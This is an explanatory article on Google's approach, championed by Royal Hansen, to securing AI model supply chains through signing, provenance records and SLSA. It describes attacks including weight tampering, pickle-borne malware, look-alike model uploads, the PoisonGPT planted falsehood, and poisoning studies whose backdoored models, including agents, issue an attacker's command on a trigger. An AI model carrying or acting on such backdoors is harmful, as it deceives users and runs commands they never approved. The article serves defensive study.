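# Royal Hansen and Google on securing the supply chain of AI models and data

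## Why Hansen wants AI covered by software supply-chain security

The AI supply chain consists of the data and code that go into a deployed AI model and the steps of training, storing and delivering it. Someone who can alter any part of this chain may be able to alter the model. Royal Hansen, Google's vice president of engineering for privacy, safety and security, argues that companies should protect it with the methods they already use for other software. He made the case in 2023 in two co-signed Google blog posts and a long podcast interview. Google's engineers published most of the technical detail separately, under their own names.

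Hansen studied computer science at Yale and started out as a software developer. He moved into security at @stake, a small company that, as he recalled in Brunswick Review's *On security, digital hygiene & the cobbler's children*, offered banks hackers who would test their controls by trying to break in. He then spent most of his career in finance, with senior posts at American Express, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Fidelity, and joined Google around 2018. His official biography for a congressional hearing, *Royal Hansen, VP of Engineering, Google* (2025), describes his leadership of the privacy, safety and security team in the past tense. But Hansen (2025) gave the title as current in his testimony at the same hearing, *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, and he still used it in February 2026.

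### How a model reaches its users

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper that Hansen did not co-write, describes how AI models are usually developed and distributed. Developers collect and clean data, write code that defines the model's structure, and train the model using a framework, a ready-made library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until its predictions come close to the examples in the data. The developers then save the weights to a file and often upload it to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, where other people download models to build into applications.

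Many of those people first fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. A hospital supplier might take a general image-recognition model and fine-tune it on medical scans to find abnormalities in X-rays. Every file stored in this process, whether a dataset, a program or a model, is called an artifact.

The simplest check on an artifact is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if anyone changes the file. A hash is little use on its own, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can probably replace the hash printed next to it. The publisher therefore adds a cryptographic signature by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Provenance is a record of what went into an artifact and how its makers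 produced it. The makers sign this record too, because it helps with security only if attackers can't quietly rewrite it.

### SolarWinds

The standard example of a software supply-chain attack is the one on SolarWinds, whose Orion software many US government agencies and private companies used. In 2020 intruders planted a Trojan horse in the process that produced Orion's updates, and the updates opened backdoors in the networks of thousands of organisations. The malicious function was in the software by March and nobody detected it until December, according to the Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021). *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) attributes the attack to the Russian espionage group long known as APT29.

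The attackers altered the product at its source and let the supplier deliver it, so they did not have to break into each victim separately. Customers who installed their updates installed the backdoor. A signature that the supplier added at the end of the corrupted process would not have helped, because it would have matched the altered update. This is why one would want provenance as well as signatures.

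Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish attacks like this from vulnerabilities, which are usually unintentional flaws. Their example is Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging library Log4j, which sat as many as twelve layers deep in other companies' software. Hansen had written about both attacks and vulnerabilities before he wrote about AI, and his position on AI extends that earlier campaign. In *Google supports CSRB call for open source security improvements*, Hansen and Venables (2022) responded to a government review of Log4j. Five months later, in *New insights for defending the software supply chain*, Hansen (2022) ranked supply-chain security among the most critical national security risks facing governments.

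### The argument of 2023

The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is a set of security guidelines for AI that Google published on June 8, 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023) reports that Hansen and Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's security chief, wrote the announcement. They said SAIF was inspired by established software development practices, including controlling the supply chain. The first of its six elements is to expand strong security foundations to AI, but the description of that element doesn't mention supply chains. The example given there is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, and the suggested defence is the input filtering that developers already use to protect databases.

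Hansen makes the supply-chain argument in *SAIF*, an episode of the podcast The Secure Developer, in an interview with Guy Podjarny, founder of the security company Snyk. The podcast directory Metacast dates the episode to October 2, 2023. The conversation was friendly, and both men were active in the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that works on software supply chains.

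Hansen says of AI systems, "It's all software. It's all data." He therefore wants people to discuss the integrity of models and their training data using the schemes that already exist for software, such as SLSA and the software bill of materials. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a graded standard for how trustworthy a build process and its provenance are, and a software bill of materials lists a program's components. A model runs on a server, next to ordinary programs and with access to the internet, so he advises any company to start by listing the packages and code that produced the model and that now run alongside it.

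If AI is software and data, the old questions about software also apply to it, such as where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. Podjarny makes this point in the interview, and Hansen agrees. Maruseac (2024), a Google engineer, later gave a fuller list of questions in slides for a webinar at NIST, the US standards institute: which datasets went into the model, who published it, and whether someone could have swapped in a tampered version. Apart from the question about datasets, a buyer of ordinary software would ask much the same.

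The answers matter more for AI because inspecting the product reveals less. Google (2023) warned in a technical post that October that inspection can't settle whether someone has injected bad behaviour into a model, and likened the task to reverse-engineering a program to find malware. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish the two tasks. Engineers can feasibly reverse-engineer an ordinary program, they write, whereas nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its weights. Their account is better, and it both supports and weakens Hansen's case. Records of origin become more valuable when inspection fails, but a defender who has reason to doubt those records also has less to fall back on than with normal software, so "it's all software" is only partly true.

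Hansen told Podjarny that his biggest worry was that the industry, in its rush to adopt AI, would throw out 25 years of experience in software security and build on what he called a "shaky stack". The resulting holes might have nothing to do with AI itself. His example of that experience is how Google dealt with cross-site scripting, a common attack on web pages. Its security team built the correct input handling into the company's shared code and then scanned for whether developers were using it, instead of trying to find every faulty version that tens of thousands of developers might write. Hansen wants equivalent building blocks for AI, so that the people who make models don't have to think about security each time. Many of them have never come across SLSA or a bill of materials, and they would have to rediscover both if AI security became a separate discipline.

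Venables made a similar point in June 2023, when he told Axios that basic measures can manage many of the risks of AI (*Google lays out its vision for securing AI*). This is a strong argument against neglecting the basics. It doesn't establish that the basics are enough, and Hansen doesn't claim that they are.

The remaining premise is about timing. In a talk at his old university that November, Hansen said that "the whole supply chain needs to be safe" and that the infrastructure of the century was only now being built (Yale Daily News, 2023). In the white paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues argue more explicitly for acting early. They write that the software industry often had to refit existing systems after attackers had exploited them, and that AI developers can still build in protection from the start, before the problems get harder to solve. But Hansen told Podjarny that companies shouldn't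 wait until they have figured everything out, because they would miss too many opportunities.

### Where the comparison with software strains

Hansen grants that people don't develop models the way they develop programs. Programmers record each change to their code as a commit, and a build system turns the code into something that runs. Supply-chain protections apply at those two steps. AI researchers iterate much faster and produce much bigger outputs, so treating each iteration like a commit and a build is "just not going to work." He would instead put the work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where researchers can experiment for a while without endangering the company's other systems.

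He describes the sandbox as a problem that Google's security and research teams were working on together, but he gives no design for it. He also doesn't say what the researchers should record about their work inside it. Chaudhuri and colleagues are stricter than Hansen. They treat training as the equivalent of a software build and recommend recording provenance for every new checkpoint, meaning every saved state of the weights.

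The way AI teams work is another difficulty. Podjarny observed that data scientists often develop directly in live systems and keep poor track of data versions, and he asked whether a security team has to fix those habits before it can do anything else. Hansen called it a great point but didn't quite answer the question, talking instead about cooperation between security staff and researchers. He later added that some AI teams had developed separately from the IT department, with new tools that nobody had connected to the usual development pipelines. Such a team has to set up the routines that existing protections depend on before those protections can be extended to AI.

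Hansen's argument is stronger once a model is finished. He would treat a deployed model like a configuration file, a file of settings that changes what a program does. Companies already run integrity checks on the binaries, or compiled programs, on their servers to make sure that each is the approved version. He wants the same checks on a model's weights, both at deployment and while the model is running, so that nobody can tamper with or steal them.

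Comparing model weights to settings is mainly right, since altering either will make a flawless application misbehave. But the comparison probably makes models sound safer than they are, because an engineer can usually read a settings file and see what is wrong with it, which is harder to do with weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues prefer to treat models as programs, and note that some model formats can carry code that runs on the user's machine. Either way, the advice is to check the file before using it. The check confirms that the file is the one somebody approved, but not whether they should have approved it.

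### Who has to worry about poisoned data

Podjarny pressed this point. He said he could secure a file once he trusted it, but asked about the stage before that. He meant data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

Hansen replied that only a few companies train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. Everyone else uses one over the internet or gets a distilled version, a smaller model derived from it. He argued that for most of them, the issue is what happens at runtime, when they can filter what goes into the model and watch for abuse. He added that Google puts a lot of effort into the data behind its own models.

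The companies that train foundation models are the ones in a position to check the training data, but their users also bear the risk. Similarly, the integrity of Orion's updates was not a matter for SolarWinds alone, because its customers ended up with the backdoors. If a handful of companies supply everyone's base models, one poisoned model can reach a very large number of users.

Podjarny's own objection was that some companies fall between the few that train foundation models and the many that only use them. These companies fine-tune an open model, and he said any useful adaptation probably involves some fine-tuning. Hansen agreed. He said this work was a whole discipline, similar to training foundation models, and that its experts were AI specialists, so security teams would have to work closely with them. Google had brought three AI researchers into its red team, the group that attacks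 the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Hansen said companies that tune models need to work out what control they can get from the model itself and what they must add between the model and its users.

In reply to the objection, Hansen accepts that training is a current security problem for many more companies than he first suggested. He advises them on staffing and testing but gives no method for checking the model they downloaded or the data they are about to add. That gap is surprising, because the purpose of supply-chain security is to trace components to their source. Testing alone can't fill it, because testers see a model's response to only a tiny share of possible inputs, and an input they never try may trigger a backdoor.

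Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that if a base model's maker trained it maliciously, or if someone tampered with it before fine-tuning, every model derived from it is at risk. They recommend recording the provenance of the base model and of every dataset used to tune it. A fine-tuner can do this only if the base model's supplier has published a record of its provenance.

### The announcement of October 2023

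On October 26, three weeks after the podcast, Hansen and Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, announced two measures in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023). Google would extend its bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws, to attacks specific to generative AI, with published guidelines on what counts. It was also releasing first prototypes of two supply-chain tools. One signs models with Sigstore, a free public service for signing software, and the other verifies SLSA attestations, which are signed statements about how an artifact was built. Richardson and Hansen called these early steps. The signing work led to a first stable software library, which Google launched in April 2025 with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer (Google, 2025).

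In this post, Hansen and Richardson wrote that SAIF's first principle means securing the components that machine learning depends on against threats such as model tampering and data poisoning. The June text had not included the supply chain under that principle. Other people wrote the technical explanation. Security Boulevard's *AI needs transparency* (2023) names Mihai Maruseac, Sarah Meiklejohn and Mark Lodato as the writers of the companion post on Google's security blog, and all three also co-wrote the 2024 white paper, which has nine authors. Hansen's name is on neither, so the detailed claims in them about what signatures and provenance can do come from their writers.

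Richardson and Hansen list tampering and poisoning together, as if the same tools dealt with both. They say Sigstore helps verify that software is what it is claimed to be. But a model would pass this check if its maker unknowingly trained it on poisoned data and then signed it.

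## Tampered weights and what a model signature proves

Tampering with a model means changing it after it is trained and before it is used. Chaudhuri and colleagues give two examples. An attacker could copy a model and fine-tune the copy on chosen data until it produces objectionable output, or an insider could overwrite a few of the weights directly. Google proposes model signing as a defence against both.

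Signing does not protect weights from theft. A thief who copies them breaches their confidentiality but leaves them unchanged, so the stolen copy would pass every check for tampering. Hansen did not distinguish theft from tampering when he compared weights to a configuration file and asked for integrity checks against both. Chaudhuri and colleagues do distinguish them, and leave confidentiality for a separate paper.

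Malicious code in a model file is a separate problem, because it attacks the user's computer and need not affect the model's answers. In 2023 and early 2024, people who downloaded certain shared models received programs that could steal data or open a backdoor on their machines. Attackers can hide such code in files made with pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects, because loading a pickle file can run code stored inside it. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend replacing pickle with SafeTensors, a format that holds the weights as plain numbers. They warn that some other common formats have the same weakness, including PyTorch's .pth files, which can use pickle internally. SafeTensors avoids this weakness, but an attacker can still store altered weights in it.

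### Why users need to know that a model is unchanged

Chaudhuri and colleagues argue for signing models because neither reading the weights nor testing can show everything a model will do. Google adds that an attacker can build a backdoor into a model's structure as well as alter its weights. Users who can't detect tampering by examining a model can still check its signature to confirm that nobody has changed it since its maker signed it. This assurance is narrower than most users want, and its value depends on how much they trust the maker.

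### How signing works

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry body called the Coalition for Secure AI, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describe essentially the same procedure:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model. It can split very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path next to its hash.
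3. It signs the manifest, so that a single signature covers the whole model, and stores the result in a separate file.
4. If the developer uses Sigstore, the program also records the signature in a public log. Anyone can read this log, and nobody can alter or remove earlier entries.
5. Before loading the model, the user's program checks who signed the manifest and whether the signature is valid. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest. One mismatch is enough for the model to fail.

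Red Hat tried this on a small language model from IBM's Granite family. The signed model passed the check. After Red Hat deleted the configuration file but left the weights unchanged, the model failed a second check.

Signing the list shows that the files belong together. If developers instead signed each file separately, as they often do with software packages, someone could combine files that don't belong together and every signature would still be valid, as Red Hat points out.

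CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it into memory. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, explain that the main processor usually does the checking while a graphics processor runs the model, so an attacker may be able to change the data after it passes the check and before the model runs.

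### Replacing long-lived keys

Hugging Face already let developers sign models with GPG, an older system in which each signer keeps a long-term secret key, but few developers used it. Chaudhuri and colleagues think this was probably because managing keys is laborious and easy to get wrong, and because signing slowed uploads. A developer has to store the key safely, replace it if it leaks, and make sure users know which public key is the right one.

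With Sigstore, a developer logs in through an existing Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and an automated training job can identify itself in a similar way. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service then issues a certificate that ties the signature to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The developer has no key to guard afterwards, and a thief who found the old key could not use it to sign anything new. Users can still verify the model years later because the public log holds evidence of the signing.

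This moves the risk from the key to the account. Someone who takes over a developer's account can sign models as that developer, and users' checks will pass. Such signatures appear in the log, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the signing library's documentation, tells developers to monitor the log for signatures they did not make. That helps only if somebody is monitoring it, and probably only after the first users have downloaded the bad model.

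### From prototype to specification

Google announced the code in October 2023, but it had been in a public repository since that August. The following April, Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023) still described the project as experimental and not ready for every production use. The first stable version came out on April 4, 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it each time someone later uploads it to a hub, puts it into an application, or trains another model from it.

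On June 25, 2025, the project's leaders made the signature file format a separate specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that other tools could read and write it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that OMS works with any model format and doesn't require Sigstore. A company can sign with its own certificates or with a bare key. Version 1.1.1 of the library followed on October 10, 2025, and its signatures carry the format label v1.0. The library's package page still listed it as alpha.

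According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the notes that accompany each version, the first stable release had a bug in its command-line tool. When a model failed verification, the tool could also report that it had passed and return the success code. An automated pipeline that relied on that code would have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

Speed was an early worry because models are much larger than most software. Sigstore published timings for the prototype from a single run on each of two machines. On a server with 48 virtual processors, the program signed the 14-gigabyte language model Falcon-7B in 2.1 seconds and verified it in 1.8. On a small machine with two virtual processors, each operation took about two minutes. If time grows in proportion to size, a 100-gigabyte model would take around 13 seconds to verify on the server and 15 minutes on the small machine. Spoczynski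 and Melara, who work at Intel and propose moving the hashing to graphics processors, say that a model of that size usually takes several minutes. That delay is tolerable for a company that installs a model once a month, but it becomes a real problem for a company that checks dozens of versions a day or starts new servers whenever demand rises.

### One model, four attacks

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model as three files: the weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The laboratory hashes all three, signs the manifest of hashes through Sigstore, and uploads everything to a model hub. Verification reliably detects only one of the four attacks below, the alteration of a file.

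If an attacker breaks into the hub and changes the weights after the laboratory has signed them, their hash no longer matches the manifest and verification fails. If the attacker also edits the manifest to match, the laboratory's signature no longer matches it, so verification still fails. The attacker's best remaining option is to delete the signature and hope that users accept an unsigned model, so the protection depends on users refusing unsigned models.

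They also have to make sure that the manifest covers all three files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which developers sign only some of a model's files, such as the weights, and treat templates and configuration as freely editable. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour through the unsigned files. Signing the complete release and verifying all of it before use prevents this. But version 1.1.0 of the signing library added an option to ignore files that the manifest doesn't list, which is convenient for stray notes and logs but risky if the application will load one of the ignored files.

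An attacker can alter a model, upload it under a name that differs from the laboratory's by one letter, and sign it with their own account. The signature is valid and all the hashes match. To verify the model, the user must supply the expected signer's identity and the login service behind it, because the library has no default. Verification fails if the user enters the real laboratory's identity, but passes if they copy the identity from the fake page.

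In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin altered an open language model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon and otherwise answered normally. They work at Mithril Security, which was developing a product to certify where models come from. The genuine model comes from the research group EleutherAI, and Huynh and Hardouin uploaded their altered version to Hugging Face under the misspelled name EleuterAI. They could not have uploaded it to the group's real page, because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload there.

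The demonstration supports the claim that a model can pass a safety test and still contain a planted falsehood. The altered model's accuracy on one benchmark, ToxiGen, differed from the original's by 0.1%. But ToxiGen is about toxic language and was unlikely to detect a mistake about the moon, so the result does not show that every evaluation would miss it. The demonstration also did not show that the trick works on people. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that users downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh told Vice that they were probably people who knew about the alteration and wanted to study it, and the page warned that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI.

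Google claimed in October 2023 that signatures make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because the altered model will either fail verification or lead back to the attacker. It will fail verification if EleutherAI signs its models and the user insists on EleutherAI's signature. The claim about tracing the attacker is too optimistic, because a signature leads back to an account, and an attacker can open one for the purpose. Google also wanted model hubs to put a badge on every signed model. If the badge shows only that a signature is valid, it would appear on the look-alike too and might make it more convincing. Users need to get the publisher's signing identity from somewhere other than the page they are trying to check.

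If an intruder in the laboratory's systems changes the weights before anyone signs them, the laboratory can unknowingly sign the corrupted model, and verification will then pass for every user. Google says in its 2025 post that the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Signing the weights earlier leaves less time for someone to tamper with them undetected. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that the person who trains a model and the person who publishes it may be different, and that the trainer may not trust the publisher or the storage in between. If the training job signs the weights as soon as it finishes, checking the signature will reveal a later change made inside the company. The library can also sign checkpoints during a long training run, so that an attacker can't make an interrupted job restart from a corrupted one. The developers left this off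 by default because it can cause delays. Users can't tell from a signature, however early, whether the training data or process was bad, so they need provenance for that.

**An attacker can serve an old version with a valid signature.** Suppose the laboratory discovers a serious flaw in its model and publishes a corrected version with a new signature. An attacker who controls the hub can keep giving users the old files with the old signature. Verification passes because the laboratory signed those files and they haven't changed. Sigstore's certificates expire within minutes, but that doesn't prevent the attack because Sigstore deliberately keeps old signatures verifiable.

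Google's 2025 post goes too far in saying that the public log ensures that "any user would get the exact same model." The log contains valid entries for both the old and new versions, and the ordinary check doesn't test which is newer. CoSAI is more careful when it writes that signing eliminates the risk of a hub *altering* a model, since serving an old version doesn't alter it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues listed the model's version among the details they hoped to add to the signature file later. Even with a version number in the signature, users would have to learn from the laboratory which version is current. Until version numbers are added, users can compare the hash of the whole model with one that the laboratory publishes for its latest release, as long as they don't get that hash from the hub.

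### The objection that a signed model can still be bad

All four cases concern whether users have the model that the laboratory meant to give them. An obvious objection is that users care more about whether the model is good. A careless or malicious developer can sign a biased or unreliable model, and users may well take a valid signature as evidence of quality.

CoSAI's paper, which Maruseac co-edited, supports model signing but acknowledges that signing does not in itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and that developers must also test and document their models. It says a signature can also carry further claims. For example, a developer could sign a statement that the model reached a certain score on a certain test, and an outside evaluator could sign another. Users would decide whose claims they trust, then check that nobody had changed those claims. If a claim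 turned out to be false, users would know who had made it and could stop trusting that party.

This is a reasonable answer for established companies, which have a reputation to lose, but it is much weaker against an attacker who needs to deceive people only once. A signed test score is also no more reliable than the test, and PoisonGPT would have passed ToxiGen without anyone faking the result. The signature is still useful in both situations because it identifies which model the evaluator tested. Without it, a developer could submit one model for testing and release another.

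Users can check a model's signature themselves only if they have its files. Sharif points out, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that Sigstore signs stored model files, not the answers a model gives. Many of the companies Hansen described to Podjarny use someone else's model over the internet. They have no weights to hash, so they must rely on the provider to verify the model and to run the one it verified.

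## Poisoned data, compromised training and what provenance records prove

A model signature doesn't show how the signer made the model, so it is valid even if someone corrupted the training code or data. In its technical post of October 2023, Google listed compromised source control and compromised training among the attacks that signing doesn't cover, and proposed provenance records for them.

### What counts as provenance

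Chaudhuri and colleagues want a model's provenance record to list the datasets, any base model, the training code, the framework and the systems that ran the job, with cryptographic signatures for the inputs and outputs. They consider the record useful for security only if a trusted system, isolated from interference, writes it during the build and signs it. If a researcher entered the same facts in a spreadsheet a week later, nobody else could verify them.

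Other records overlap with provenance. A software bill of materials lists a product's components but not how the product was made. Data lineage records what developers did to the data before training, such as removing duplicates or adding labels, but it doesn't have to include signatures or details of the machines used. A model card is the maker's own description of a model and its intended uses.

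Chaudhuri and colleagues think SLSA provenance and a model card together contain all the information that a special bill of materials for machine learning would, though they say they might change their minds. Governments have leaned towards the bill of materials. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in 2023 that bills of materials should cover AI models and their data, and the G7 countries' agencies have since backed the idea. For tracing poisoned data, the choice of format probably matters less than whether an attacker can forge the record.

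### From Borg to SLSA

Google's proposal grew out of Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), a system it runs internally. Borg, the software that starts and manages programs in Google's data centres, launches more than four billion containers, or packaged programs, a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). Google built BAB to stop an employee acting alone, or anyone using a stolen employee account, from putting unapproved code into production.

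Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how Google checks code before running it. A second engineer must approve each code change. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and signs a record of the sources, dependencies and settings it used. When someone asks Borg to run the program, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) compares the record with the service's policy. Borg refuses to start a program that fails, even if the person asking has permission to deploy it. BAB checks running programs again at least once a day. Staff can override the check in an emergency, but they must give a reason, and the security team gets an alert.

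The same document makes an exception for the iterative development of machine-learning code. Google found that this work isn't well suited to human review before deployment, so it uses "alternative controls", which it doesn't describe. The system Google offers as a pattern for AI therefore already works differently for part of Google's own AI development.

In 2021 Google published a version of BAB for other organisations under the name SLSA, and soon afterwards donated it to OpenSSF. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels for the build process:

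| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of how the build system made the package | Honest mistakes, since forging the record is trivial |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record itself | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A hardened service that keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Tampering during the build, including by insiders |

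The higher SLSA levels don't let developers control the provenance record, because an attacker could steal an engineer's account and start a training job. If that job writes its own record and can access the signing key, the attacker can train on a poisoned dataset and sign a record that names the clean one. At L3, the build service writes the record and holds the key, so the attacker would have to break into the service, which SLSA considers beyond most adversaries.

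Few ordinary build services can train a large model. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that AI developers would need reusable training services that support specialised processors and that whoever starts a job cannot control. In 2024 Google was still adopting SLSA for its own models and described the higher levels as particularly hard to reach, because training is long, expensive and difficult to isolate.

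### Training as a build

Chaudhuri and colleagues compare training a model to building software. The datasets, the framework and the code that defines the model's structure are the sources and dependencies, and the model is the finished package. They treat the steps before and after training as builds too. Cleaning a dataset produces a new dataset, whose record should link to the original. Quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely, produces a new model. If every step has a record, an investigator can follow the links from a deployed model back to the raw data.

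Google argued in 2023 that SLSA needs no special extension for machine learning, though it also called for more work on describing datasets and pretrained models as dependencies. It noted that developers could already train a model on an existing SLSA service such as GitHub Actions if the training didn't need graphics processors or similar hardware, a condition that excludes large language models.

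Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Programmers have mature tools that track every change to their code, but a dataset's contents can change when it is cleaned, copied or extended, even if its version number stays the same. A record that names the dataset may therefore refer to different data at different times.

BAB also relies on a second engineer reading each change, but a training dataset may be far too large for anyone to review with confidence after every update.

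Training also tends to be less orderly than a software build. Developers often improvise steps across several systems without a central script, and a build service can record only what passes through it. Because training runs are long and costly, many training libraries let engineers load new data or code into a running job. Each way of doing this must also be secured and recorded, and such changes make it much harder to repeat the process and check that it gives the same result, which is one of the best tests of an ordinary build.

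The lack of human review is probably the most serious of these problems. A disciplined company could fix its version numbers and scripts, but a web-scale dataset is too large for engineers to read.

### Recording the data

Chaudhuri and colleagues compare several ways of recording which data a model used. With explicit logging, the library that loads a dataset writes an entry each time. The entries are easy to understand, but they miss any data that a job reads without using that library.

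A company can instead mine the logs of its storage systems, which record every file that any program opens. These logs are more complete, but it is often hard to work out which dataset or model a low-level entry refers to. Google was exploring this method because it already logged access to its data. A company that used both methods could compare the results and look into any file that appears only in the storage logs.

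The strictest method is sandboxed execution. Each job declares its inputs and outputs in advance, and the sandbox blocks access to anything else and records what the job used. Chaudhuri and colleagues call this the ideal, but it works only if the organisation makes every team use it, and they expect full isolation of training to be difficult and costly. Having to list inputs before each job also takes away some of the freedom that Hansen wanted sandboxes to give researchers.

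A company must also decide how much detail to keep. A dataset's name is easy to record but doesn't show what the dataset contained at the time. Google's internal catalogue also stores a unique version identifier and a hash for each dataset. The most detailed option is to encode every example in a cryptographic structure that reveals whether a particular document was in the training data, but this takes more storage and effort. A company that keeps its datasets could simply search them, so the structure seems most useful to outsiders who can't see the data.

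In 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledged that data provenance "does not convey the supply chain integrity of data." A record could identify the dataset a job used without proving that nobody had tampered with the data. They were considering signing datasets to address this.

Progress since then has been slow. When OpenSSF announced the first stable model-signing library in April 2025, dataset signatures were still a next step. A talk at SciPy (2025) presented a way to cover datasets and models in one signed manifest. That October, Chuvakin's *Same same but also different* (2025) still described the level of detail and the integrity checks for datasets as complex. SLSA (2025) added a Source Track in version 1.2, but that track protects source code. SLSA's *What's new* lists a Dependencies Track, which might suit datasets better, as part of a working draft.

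Researchers have gone further than the standards. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built a prototype at Intel, described in *Atlas*, that runs training inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where the hardware can provide evidence of which software is running. They tested it by fine-tuning two existing models, a much smaller task than training a large model across many data centres. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes mathematical proofs that link a fine-tuned model to its declared training data, but states that verifying training is "hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

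Standard practice has not caught up with the white paper. The abstract of an October 2026 talk listed by OpenSSF (2026) states that AI models "remain outside" SLSA and similar frameworks. This is a slight overstatement, since Spoczynski and colleagues had already noted some use of SLSA for fine-tuning.

### One bad dataset and forty models

Good records are useful when, for example, a firm that runs 40 models learns that an attacker has poisoned one of its datasets. In this invented case, the firm trained six of the models on that dataset and later fine-tuned three more from those six.

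If the firm has kept provenance for every model, it can find the six by searching the records for the dataset's hash, and the other three by searching for models that list any of the six as their base. It can then take nine models out of service and leave 31 running. Without records, it has to suspect all 40. If investigating and retraining a model costs $50,000 on average, the firm would spend $450,000 with records and $2 million without them.

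The saving depends on the records being complete. If they list datasets but not base models, the firm finds six poisoned models but leaves three others in use, believing them clean. If a team loaded the dataset into a running job by a route the records don't cover, the firm also misses a tenth. An incomplete record can be worse than none in this respect, because a firm without records would know that it had to check everything. If the attacker poisoned only the latest version of the dataset, the firm could use recorded hashes, but not names alone, to clear any model that used an earlier version.

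Knowing which models to retrain is valuable because they cannot be dependably repaired. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) reports that there is no known effective way to remove a backdoor once a model has learned it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Recent experiments suggest that the firm would be mistaken to spare any of the nine models just because the bad dataset was a tiny part of that model's training data.

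### How few documents are enough

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested researchers' assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. If they were right, poisoning larger models would take more documents, because larger models train on more data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and trained each configuration three times to allow for chance. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger and behave normally otherwise.

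The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned existing models. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to an attack with a fixed number of poisoned ones. The fine-tuning result matters because, as Podjarny pointed out to Hansen, many companies adapt someone else's model with their own data.

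The experiment has important limits. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related test, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor. Anthropic says it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. 100 documents also can't be assumed safe, because only one kind of attack was shown to fail at that number.

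In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned the initial training data of models with up to four billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived the later training. In one version of the attack, poison that made up 0.1% of the initial training text led the largest model to issue the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of test prompts. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate fell to 1.4%, though that result comes from a single training run.

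So 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. When the behaviour was more complicated and the model had gone through full training, ten times as many produced only a weak backdoor. But even a weak backdoor is serious in an agent with many users. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data, rather than writing enough of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) makes that less reassuring by showing that public discussion pages are a feasible way to inject text into web-scale training data. It also presents a method for estimating how much of that text gets past developers' filters.

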